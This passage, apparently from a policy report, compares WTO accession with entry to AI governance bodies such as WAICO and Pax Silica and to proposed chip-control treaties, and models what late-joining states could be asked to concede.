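New members most reliably kept promises that were precise and visible. China cut its tariffs and abolished its quotas on schedule, and Russia corrected its excess duties after a ruling. China still broke its very specific promise on export duties, but the precision of that promise gave other members a case they could win. Promises about how the state should behave towards its own companies were harder to check, and members seldom tried to enforce them.

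A clear deadline was not enough when nobody had a strong reason to act on a breach. China filed its subsidy reports years late, but exporters can't point to sales they lost because a report was late. Russia's food ban was obvious, and the governments it targeted still did not bring a WTO case over it.

When reforms are due before entry, incumbents can wait to see them before admitting the applicant. Viet Nam passed its investment law and Comoros ended its rice monopoly while members could still refuse consent. But a government can reverse early reforms later, as Russia did, and applicants may choose to do the easier things first. No study has yet compared promises due before entry with similar promises due afterward. Brotto and colleagues call for research that matches individual reforms to individual commitments, which would be a first step toward that comparison.

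Comoros may provide a small test. It ended the rice monopoly before it joined, but promised to replace several internal taxes with a value-added tax only after joining. If it delays the new tax, members can complain or bring a dispute, but they can no longer withhold membership.

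## How states join the AI bodies that exist or have been drafted

WTO members could get Comoros to make reforms because it wanted to join and they could refuse. The international AI bodies that governments have set up require much less of new members. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, is open to any state. Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, has more than tripled its signatories in eight months. Researchers have also drafted stricter arrangements, in which a state that stayed outside would lose access to markets or chips.

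### WAICO's founders

In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, twenty-nine states became founding members of WAICO by signing the agreement that creates it, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories, which included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, joined without a working party having examined their laws.

WAICO deals only with civilian AI. According to Magliveras, a professor of international law who has described the agreement article by article, it is to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, help countries build skills, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. Its two organs are a Council of all members, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out.

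Eight more states signed two weeks after the ceremony. CCTV News (2026) reported that Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July and that Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed at one meeting with an assistant foreign minister on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said there were 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

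WAICO's hosts kept the founding list open, so late signatories also count as founders. This left no deadline for other governments to exploit, unlike when China tried to become a founder of the WTO.

Under Article 15, the agreement does not enter into force until three states have ratified it. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November (Xinhua, 2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. WAICO therefore needed at least two more ratifications before it could have a Council, so no Council could have voted on the eight states that signed in late July.

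### Article 10 and the Council's votes

Under Article 10, membership is open to all states, and the Council approves applications. Magliveras notes that the article sets no criteria or requirements. States that don't want to join can request observer status, which the Council may also grant to intergovernmental organisations, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European standards office in China.

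A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) predicted in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that WAICO would have no political test for entry. They compared how 15 AI initiatives admit members, though some are declarations or laws that nobody joins in the ordinary sense. Four were open to any state: WAICO itself, an earlier Chinese initiative, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel. Another four screened members by shared values. The Global Partnership on AI, for example, defined itself in 2020 by human rights and its members' democratic values. Of the remaining seven, the OECD's AI principles were limited by capability, and the others were regional or limited to a club.

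A values test differs from WTO accession because a government that fails the test can't make up for it by cutting tariffs. The test may be as hard on late joiners as WTO accession is, since a state's political system takes longer to change than its customs code.

Before the July agreement, Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for formal structure, the joint lowest score in their comparison. The agreement has since supplied the missing rules on paper, including voting rules.

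Article 7 sets the quorum at two-thirds of all members. The Council decides by consensus, but if it cannot reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. If WAICO has 38 members, at least 26 must attend (two-thirds of 38 is 25.3). If exactly 26 attend and all of them vote, 18 votes are enough to pass a decision (two-thirds of 26 is 17.3). The table shows the same calculation for three sizes of Council, again assuming that every member present votes.

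| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend | Votes that block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes for a Council of 29 and one vote for a Council of three. Both fall short of two-thirds, since 13 out of 20 is 65% and one out of two is half. They would be right only if a member abstained, because rules of this kind normally exclude abstentions. With 20 members present and one abstaining, 13 of the 19 votes cast would be enough. With two present and one abstaining, one vote would decide, so Magliveras's worry about a tiny Council has some basis.

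For an applicant, the main difference from the WTO is that a single objecting member can delay its admission to WAICO while the Council seeks consensus, but cannot block it permanently. If all 38 members voted, it would take 13 to keep the applicant out. Absent members affect only the quorum, whereas in a WTO vote they count against the applicant.

WTO members soon stopped using their voting rule for accessions. WAICO's members may do the same, because consensus gives each of them a veto. WAICO's text allows them to stop a single member from blocking an applicant, as Georgia blocked Russia at the WTO, but only if they are willing to outvote that member.

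### Could the Council attach terms later?

The Council's first members will be the states that ratify first, and there may be far fewer than 38 of them. If WAICO starts with three members, those three could adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations before the other signatories have a vote. The other signatories can presumably still become members by ratifying, without needing approval. A state that has not signed has to apply to the Council, whoever its members are at the time.

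As Magliveras describes it, Article 10 does not expressly forbid the Council to ask an applicant for something in return for membership. The WTO's Article XII also has no criteria, but its phrase "terms to be agreed" gives members a basis for negotiating with applicants. Article 10 opens membership to all states, so an applicant could argue that the body may not require concessions from some of them.

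In a 1948 advisory opinion on a similar question about the UN, the International Court of Justice held that a member could not make its vote for an applicant depend on conditions missing from the UN Charter. The judges could treat the Charter's list of conditions as complete, but WAICO's agreement has no such list. One lawyer might conclude that no conditions are allowed, and another that the Council is free to set them.

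For now, politics protects applicants better than the text does. China wants a large membership, and its foreign ministry said in November that it welcomed more states. An organisation competing for members has little reason to set demanding terms for joining. The voting rule also helps, because a member with a private grievance would need many others to support its demand.

WAICO's Council could gain a reason to ask applicants for concessions if WAICO came to control something scarce. For example, if China supplied cheap computing power through WAICO only to members, each new member would leave less for the rest. This is speculation, as no such plan has been announced, but it would not require a change to the agreement.

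Late joiners may face a heavier burden even if the Council never singles them out. WAICO is meant to coordinate rules and technical standards, and Magliveras thinks it could make binding ones without a new treaty. A state that joined in 2035 would then have to accept nine years of decisions on which it had no vote. SESEC asks whether the open structure will lead to real pluralism or whether members will adopt standards led by China because most of them have limited technical capacity of their own. A member that dislikes the result can leave, but it must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

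### Why Ethiopia needed only a signature

Ethiopia was one of the 29 founding nations of the AI governing body that China established (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). At the time, its WTO application was still open after more than 23 years. Ethiopia still has to ratify, but it did not have to submit a memorandum or negotiate with anyone to become a founder.

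This is because WAICO requires very little of its members. The clearest obligation is an annual contribution to the budget. The Council will set it on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes plus one for the least-developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development, and WAICO can accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves, so Ethiopia should pay little.

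In return, Ethiopia gets a vote and a claim on whatever training and technology the organisation arranges. At the conference that opened the day after the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years. That was a Chinese pledge rather than an obligation under the agreement, so membership does not guarantee Ethiopia any of them.

Seven of the 37 states on SESEC's list have been trying to join the WTO for years: Algeria, Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Serbia, Sudan and Uzbekistan. Georgia, which withheld its consent to Russia's WTO membership for five years, signed up in July to an organisation that Russia had helped found two weeks earlier. Neither country needed the other's consent to become a member, and membership gave neither any new right in the other's market.

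The WTO could not admit Ethiopia as easily as WAICO admits new members, even if WTO members were less greedy. A WTO member that lets Ethiopia in can no longer raise duties on Ethiopian coffee at will, while WAICO's members give up almost nothing when another state joins. Guey and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which an organisation accepts thin common rules in exchange for a broad membership. If WAICO later tried to limit what its members' AI companies could do, it would probably have to examine applicants much more closely. Some of the 38 signatories might not have signed if such limits had been in place from the start.

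### Pax Silica

The United States has taken a different approach with Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. According to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, seven governments signed it in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

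By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on wider access to AI and its infrastructure. At least ten countries had therefore signed the statement but not the declaration. Governments outside the supply chain group can evidently still take part in some of the cooperation, somewhat as observers can at WAICO.

Pax Silica is a statement of shared aims with no council to vote on applicants. Governments decide whom to admit in talks before the signing. The European Commission signed for the EU in June, and its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), describes the purpose as better coordination among "trusted allies and partners". The Commission announced no conditions for the EU's entry and presented the signature as a way to support its own plans for European chip production.

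Any concessions required for entry would therefore probably be in a side deal, outside the declaration. India may have made such a deal. It was not among the first seven signatories and signed in February 2026, about two weeks after it and the United States had announced the framework of an interim trade agreement. The timing is weak evidence that the two were linked, because the governments had been negotiating over tariffs since early 2025, long before Pax Silica existed. India also had its own reasons to sign, since it wants a chip industry and needs foreign partners to build one.

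If side deals accompany entry to Pax Silica, they would work differently from bilateral deals at the WTO. Pax Silica has no MFN rule, so a concession to the United States could exclude other members, and the next government to sign might never learn what the previous one had conceded. But an applicant may have to satisfy only one existing member, so a late joiner could reasonably prefer a private deal with one demanding government to a public negotiation with many.

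### Three proposals with a stronger lever

WAICO and Pax Silica do not have to force states to join. An agency that limited what AI developers may do would need some way to put states that stay out at a disadvantage, and three proposals have suggested how to do this.

Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed the first in 2023, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They wanted an international organisation to certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. A state would qualify by regulating its developers to an agreed minimum standard. Certified states would ban imports of goods that relied on AI developed in uncertified states. They might, for instance, turn away a car because a company in an uncertified state had trained its driving software.

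In principle, a late joiner would face a published standard and could meet it without offering anyone a concession. But somebody has to write the standard and revise it as AI changes. If founders kept their certificates under the old version while applicants had to meet the new one, latecomers would have to accept stricter requirements than the founders had, even without any negotiation. The proposal also leaves unclear who would judge doubtful cases. Applicants would be better protected if inspectors applied a checklist than if certified governments voted, because some of those governments would have companies that gain from keeping a competitor's products out.

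Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal would restrict trade in chips instead of finished goods. An International AI Agency would monitor national regulation, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programmes. States would also conclude a Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced AI chips. Belfield sees access to those chips as a main incentive to take part.

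This makes certification necessary for buying chips, but it may not be sufficient, because the countries that design and make advanced chips could still refuse to sell to a certified state or set further conditions. Before changing its laws, a late joiner would want to know whether certification would give it a right to buy chips or only make it eligible to buy them.

Belfield models the chips agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined. An AI agreement that fixed privileges by date would leave a late joiner nothing to negotiate. Belfield's scheme does not require such a date, but founders who already had the largest computing clusters might well want one.

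The most restrictive of the three is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, prohibit some research and track AI chips to check compliance. The parties would deny chips to states that did not join.

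The parties would have little reason to give a newcomer a higher or lower training cap than their own, so the cap leaves less to bargain over than a tariff does. The verification terms could differ, however. The founders' chips would have been counted from the start, but a state that joined five years later might have bought or built chips that nobody had recorded. The other parties would probably want to inspect it more thoroughly than they inspect one another. That would amount to a WTO-plus obligation, although a better justified one than many of those in China's protocol.

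It is also unclear how much say each of the two leading powers would have over an applicant's admission. If both had to agree, China could ask an American ally for concessions unrelated to AI, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese partner.

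## What late joiners to an AI agency could be asked to accept

No AI agency has yet examined or bargained with an applicant, so what one would ask of late joiners can only be inferred. Its demands would depend largely on what it controlled. An agency that limited AI training or decided who could buy advanced chips would have more reason than WAICO to examine applicants, and it would have something to withhold from them.

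### From tariff schedules to chip registers

A WTO applicant begins by describing its trade laws. An applicant to an AI agency would describe its AI laws and regulators, its data centres and their chips. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows how detailed this could get. Each party must register every cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register gives the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them. Parties must file it within 120 days of the start of the agreement and update it at least every 90 days after that.

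A country with one university cluster could fill this in quickly, but one with many commercial data centres would depend on records held by their owners, some of which would be foreign companies. Even so, the task is narrower than writing a trade memorandum.

In the WTO, any member may join the working party and question the applicant. Copying this for AI would be risky, because spies and saboteurs could use a list of data centres to choose targets, and some members would have companies that compete with the applicant's. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a plan to verify the Biological Weapons Convention partly out of concern for proprietary information.

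The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away from a training site, but it gives the American and Chinese governments much of the power to inspect. On-site inspectors from both countries must approve in writing any training run above 10^22 operations (about a week on 16 H100s), and either side can refuse. An applicant would probably rather be inspected by the agency's own staff.

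Bilateral demands would follow the incumbents' commercial and strategic interests. An incumbent could ask an applicant to buy its cloud services, copy its export controls or keep a rival's equipment out of its data centres. It could also set conditions as specific as those in American chip rules. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. It also requires the buyer to screen its own customers, so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely.

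Late joiners could be asked to meet some duties sooner. The MIRI draft gives parties 120 days after the agreement begins to move their large clusters into declared facilities. Incumbents could require an applicant to complete the move, and let inspectors check it, before being admitted. They might also ask for reports every 30 days instead of every 90, or for chip purchase records going back several years. A counterpart to the WTO-minus term would be a rule that lets incumbents stop selling chips to a new member on suspicion, but requires proof before they stop selling to one another.

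### When incumbents pay the applicant

The formula for vetoes, (b − k)/(n + 1), assumes that incumbents gain nothing from an applicant's entry beyond what it gives them. An agency that exists to limit dangerous AI wants risky states as members, so the formula needs another term.

Suppose the incumbents negotiate as one bloc. Membership is worth b to the applicant, and following the rules costs it k. The bloc gains e in safety if the applicant joins. If the applicant pays an entry price p, then:

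applicant's gain = b − k − p

bloc's gain = e + p

The two gains add up to b − k + e, whatever the price. If the two sides divide this equally, each gets half, so:

p = (b − k − e)/2

The table applies the formula to two invented applicants.

| | Small chip importer | Frontier holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Value of membership to the applicant (b) | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of following the rules (k) | 2 | 8 |
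| Safety gain to the bloc (e) | 1 | 20 |
| Entry price (p) | 3.5 | −9 |
| What each side gains | 4.5 | 11 |

The importer has few companies that the rules would restrict, and its absence hardly worries anyone. Its price is 3.5, which it could meet by accepting stricter inspections than the founders did or by signing a contract with an incumbent's cloud company. The holdout is a state whose companies build some of the most capable models. The rules would burden it heavily, and the bloc badly wants it to follow them. Its price is −9, which means the bloc gives it something worth 9 to join. This could be money, chips, a permanent seat with a veto, or relief from some of the rules.

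The holdout would gain 2 from joining even if nobody paid it. It can ask for 9 more because the bloc has 20 at stake, and it might ask for more later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines AI chips with built-in safeguards, notes that no mechanism would stop a country that can make its own chips from producing some without the safeguards. Members would therefore have to keep renegotiating the limits.

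The price depends heavily on how the holdout's own leaders see the danger. The term e counts only the bloc's safety, and any safety the holdout expects for itself belongs in b. If its leaders came to fear AI and valued membership at 30 instead of 10, the price would be (30 − 8 − 20)/2, or 1, and the holdout would pay to join. The MIRI draft relies on a change of this kind, with countries signing once they understand the risks better.

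An applicant can accept extra inspections and reports as a concession in return for membership. The importer can't easily refuse them but the holdout can, so the states with the fewest chips could end up with the strictest terms. The formula alone does not produce this result, because strict inspections are worth most to the bloc in the holdout's data centres, so it should be willing to offer money or chips in exchange for them. The problem arises if the bloc has little else to offer, or refuses to compensate a rival openly, and gives the holdout lighter inspections instead.

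The formula also gives applicants an incentive to become more dangerous. If the importer built a large cluster that raised e from 1 to 8, its price would fall from 3.5 to 0. Incumbents could reduce this incentive by basing an applicant's terms on its position at an earlier date, but they would find it hard to keep to that rule once the new cluster was running.

These results assume that both sides know all the values, that they are equally patient, and that neither gains anything if the talks fail. In practice a holdout would exaggerate k, which nobody outside its government could check. The model also assumes that the applicant keeps the rules after it joins. Wasil and colleagues recount that Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and that members did not suspend its rights until 2021. If the bloc thought a holdout only 50% likely to comply,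 e would drop from 20 to 10 and the payment from 9 to 4.

Treating the incumbents as a single bloc is also a strong assumption. If nine incumbents each had a veto and shared the safety gain equally, the same method would make the importer pay 7.1 in total and give the holdout only 0.2. That looks better for the incumbents, but each could hold up the payment in the hope that the others would cover its share, and the holdout might stay out.

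### When joining is worthwhile without a price

A state may stay out even if nobody charges it anything. It has to weigh the value of membership against the cost of compliance and the chance that the agency will punish it by mistake. If q is the chance of a wrongful sanction and F is what that sanction would cost, the state joins when:

b − k − qF > 0

Membership is also worth more when the agency covers more of the world's frontier AI. Suppose it is worth 10 at full coverage and proportionally less below that, so b = 10c, where c is the share of frontier capacity that the agency covers and can verify. If k is 2, F is 20 and q is 5%, the state joins once coverage passes 30%. If incumbents add entry terms that reduce the value of joining by a fixed 3.5, the state joins only once coverage passes 65%.

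This condition has no term for the incumbents' safety, so it can't explain why they would pay a holdout to join. But it includes two effects that the bargaining formula leaves out. First, demanding entry terms do the most harm when an agency is young and covers little, which is when its founders most need new members. Second, the heavy penalties an agency needs to deter cheating also put off honest states, unless its inspectors rarely make mistakes.

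### Where trade is a poor guide

WTO members lose little by keeping most outside countries waiting. An AI agency founded in the near future could face the opposite situation. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. The United States and China did not join the call, according to *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (The Hague Insider, 2026). If those 21 countries founded an agency, the most important states outside it would be the United States and China.

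Neither country seems to be in a hurry for such a body. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But they had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These direct talks improve both countries' outside options, because each can get some reassurance from the other without letting in anyone else's inspectors.

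Excluding a risky state leaves the risk in place. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a single reckless project outside an agreement could cancel out the caution of every state inside it. Members also have to spend resources monitoring outsiders, even those that do nothing dangerous. The team proposes denying outsiders chips, and points out that a few American, Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean companies dominate the supply chain. Denying chips should work against a country without a chip industry if the United States, China and their allies are all members. It would not work against the United States, and it would work less well against China, which is trying to build the whole chain at home.

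Safety rules are also harder to trade away than tariffs. A member that accepts a 12% tariff instead of 10% loses a little trade. If it lets a holdout train larger models than other members may, it may lose much of what the agreement was for. Suppose the bloc can compensate the frontier holdout only by relaxing the rules, and each unit of relief for the holdout reduces the bloc's safety by two units. With relief of r, the holdout gains 2 + r and the bloc gains 20 − 2r. The Nash bargaining solution sets r at 4, so the holdout gains 6 and the bloc 12. If the bloc could pay in money, the solution would give each side 11, which is worse for the bloc. But a smaller payment of 6, with the safety rules unchanged, would give the holdout 8 and the bloc 14, leaving both better off than relaxing the rules would.

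The MFN rule has no obvious counterpart in AI, but some concessions would benefit every member without one. An inspection that finds no hidden cluster reassures all members, whoever asked for it, while a promise to buy one country's chips helps only that country. Each incumbent therefore has a reason to leave the safety demands to others and use its veto to get something for itself. An agency that copied WTO accession without MFN might end up with many commercial side deals and few inspections.

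Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken an agency's bargaining power with importers. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed that level, and the draft acknowledges that nobody can stop people from using the ones their developers have released. Rival bodies have a similar effect if they offer training or technology on easier terms. Suppose a small importer can already get half the benefits of membership from released models and from an organisation such as WAICO. Its b then falls from 10 to 5, and its entry price from 3.5 to 1.

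Chips are harder to replace. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes this as much closer scrutiny of sales to independent data centres abroad.

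Singapore was one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica, and Brazil and Indonesia helped found WAICO, but all three were still subject to the new licences. A late joiner that expects chips in return for its concessions would need that exchange written into the agreement.

The most serious mismatch may be speed. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. Over the median WTO accession of nine years and three months, it would fall by a factor of about 26,000. The fastest accession, the Kyrgyz Republic's, took two years and eight months, enough for a fall by a factor of nearly 19. A state joining today after a median accession would have started in 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry that had been open for almost 80 years.

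An examination that took as long as the WTO's would therefore describe technology that no longer existed. Fixed limits in an accession protocol would soon be out of date as well. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites researchers who want governments to revise training thresholds as often as every couple of months. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. After that, the United States and China must both approve the change. A protocol could refer to whatever limits are in force instead of setting its own, but the applicant would then be accepting rules that others could tighten after it joined.

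### Rules the founders could write in advance

The founders could deal with some of these problems before the first applicant arrives.

Publishing the terms of entry would let a government know before it started what it had to do, and would stop existing members from adding demands along the way. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) goes furthest, leaving nothing to negotiate. Any state may accede, and the treaty binds it 30 days after it deposits its acceptance. But uniform terms leave no room to offer a holdout extra inducements, and the founders can't foresee every applicant.

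Publishing the terms of entry does not guarantee entry either. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate their arms and technology exports, has criteria for new members but still admits them by consensus. *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes a January 2025 rule in which the United States offered its most advanced chips to destinations that accepted certain safety and security measures. The United States announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. Published terms are much more useful to an applicant if they also oblige existing members to admit it and sell it chips.

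A founding window would let any state join on the founders' terms for a fixed time, perhaps two years. This would suit an agreement made in a hurry. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of states may have to act first on urgent risks, but warn that such clubs can make it harder to enlist other countries later. The club could write the rules quickly and then offer them to others unchanged during the window. However, a closing date gives incumbents the kind of leverage they had over China in 1994. A window also does little for a country that develops an AI industry only after it closes. And a frontier state could ignore the deadline, because the founders would still want it to join afterward.

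Expiry dates would stop extra obligations from outliving their purpose, as the ban on China's export duties arguably has. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a time limit for a whole agreement. If the parties can't agree within five years on when to relax the limits, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. Extra obligations on one member could reasonably expire sooner. Some have a natural end. For example, special inspections of the chips a state owned before it joined could stop once those chips wore out or became obsolete.

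The objection to ending a duty on a fixed date is that the new member may not have become trustworthy by then, and a government that planned to cheat could wait. Existing members could keep the power to renew the duty, but the new member would refuse if its consent were required, and the expiry date would mean little if it weren't. A sensible compromise would be to allow one renewal, with a written reason. The accession terms should also state which rules apply once the duty expires, since the EU and China spent years disputing what the end of China's anti-dumping clause had changed.

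If the agency admitted members by majority vote, no single member could block a state that all the others wanted, as Georgia could block Russia at the WTO. Consensus also makes an organisation slow to adapt. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia has blocked updates to Wassenaar's control lists, which led other members to impose controls outside the arrangement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes that a chosen subset of signatories could move the agreement to its next phase if unanimity looks too unlikely. Founders could use the same rule for admissions.

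An AI agency could also make admission the default, admitting any applicant that passed its inspection unless three-quarters of the members objected. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for surprise inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop them.

But chip producers such as Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could still refuse to supply an applicant if they lost the vote on admitting it. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American chip controls rely on these producers' cooperation. Some powerful states would also refuse to join a body that could outvote them. Majority admission is therefore most useful for applicants like the importer, which a single incumbent could most easily exploit.

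Provisional membership would make slow negotiations less of a problem. An applicant could open its data centres to inspectors and receive some supervised computing power while it negotiated the remaining terms. The bloc would get part of its safety gain in months, and the applicant would not have to wait years to benefit. Taiwan offers a precedent for inspection without membership, since it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement that also includes the United States. The MIRI draft suggests something similar for Taiwan's chip factories.

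Provisional status could become permanent. Incumbents have less reason to grant the applicant a vote once inspectors have access, and the applicant has less reason to accept further duties once it has chips. The agency could reduce this risk by tying each stage of access to a specific inspection and setting a date by which members must decide on full membership.

A ban on unrelated demands, such as Georgia's demand over its border with Russia, would mainly protect weak applicants. An AI agency could require every demand to concern AI safety and to appear in writing. This rule would be hard to enforce if members could vote no without giving a reason. A member that wanted a mining contract could keep asking questions about data centre security until it got the contract.

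A complete ban on unrelated concessions might also keep out the state the agency needs most. If the founders have to offer a frontier holdout something to join, it is safer for everyone if they offer something other than weaker inspections, probably trade concessions or technology. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the two leaders left open, and either could become part of such a deal. A narrower rule would forbid incumbents to demand unrelated concessions from an applicant but allow them to offer some.
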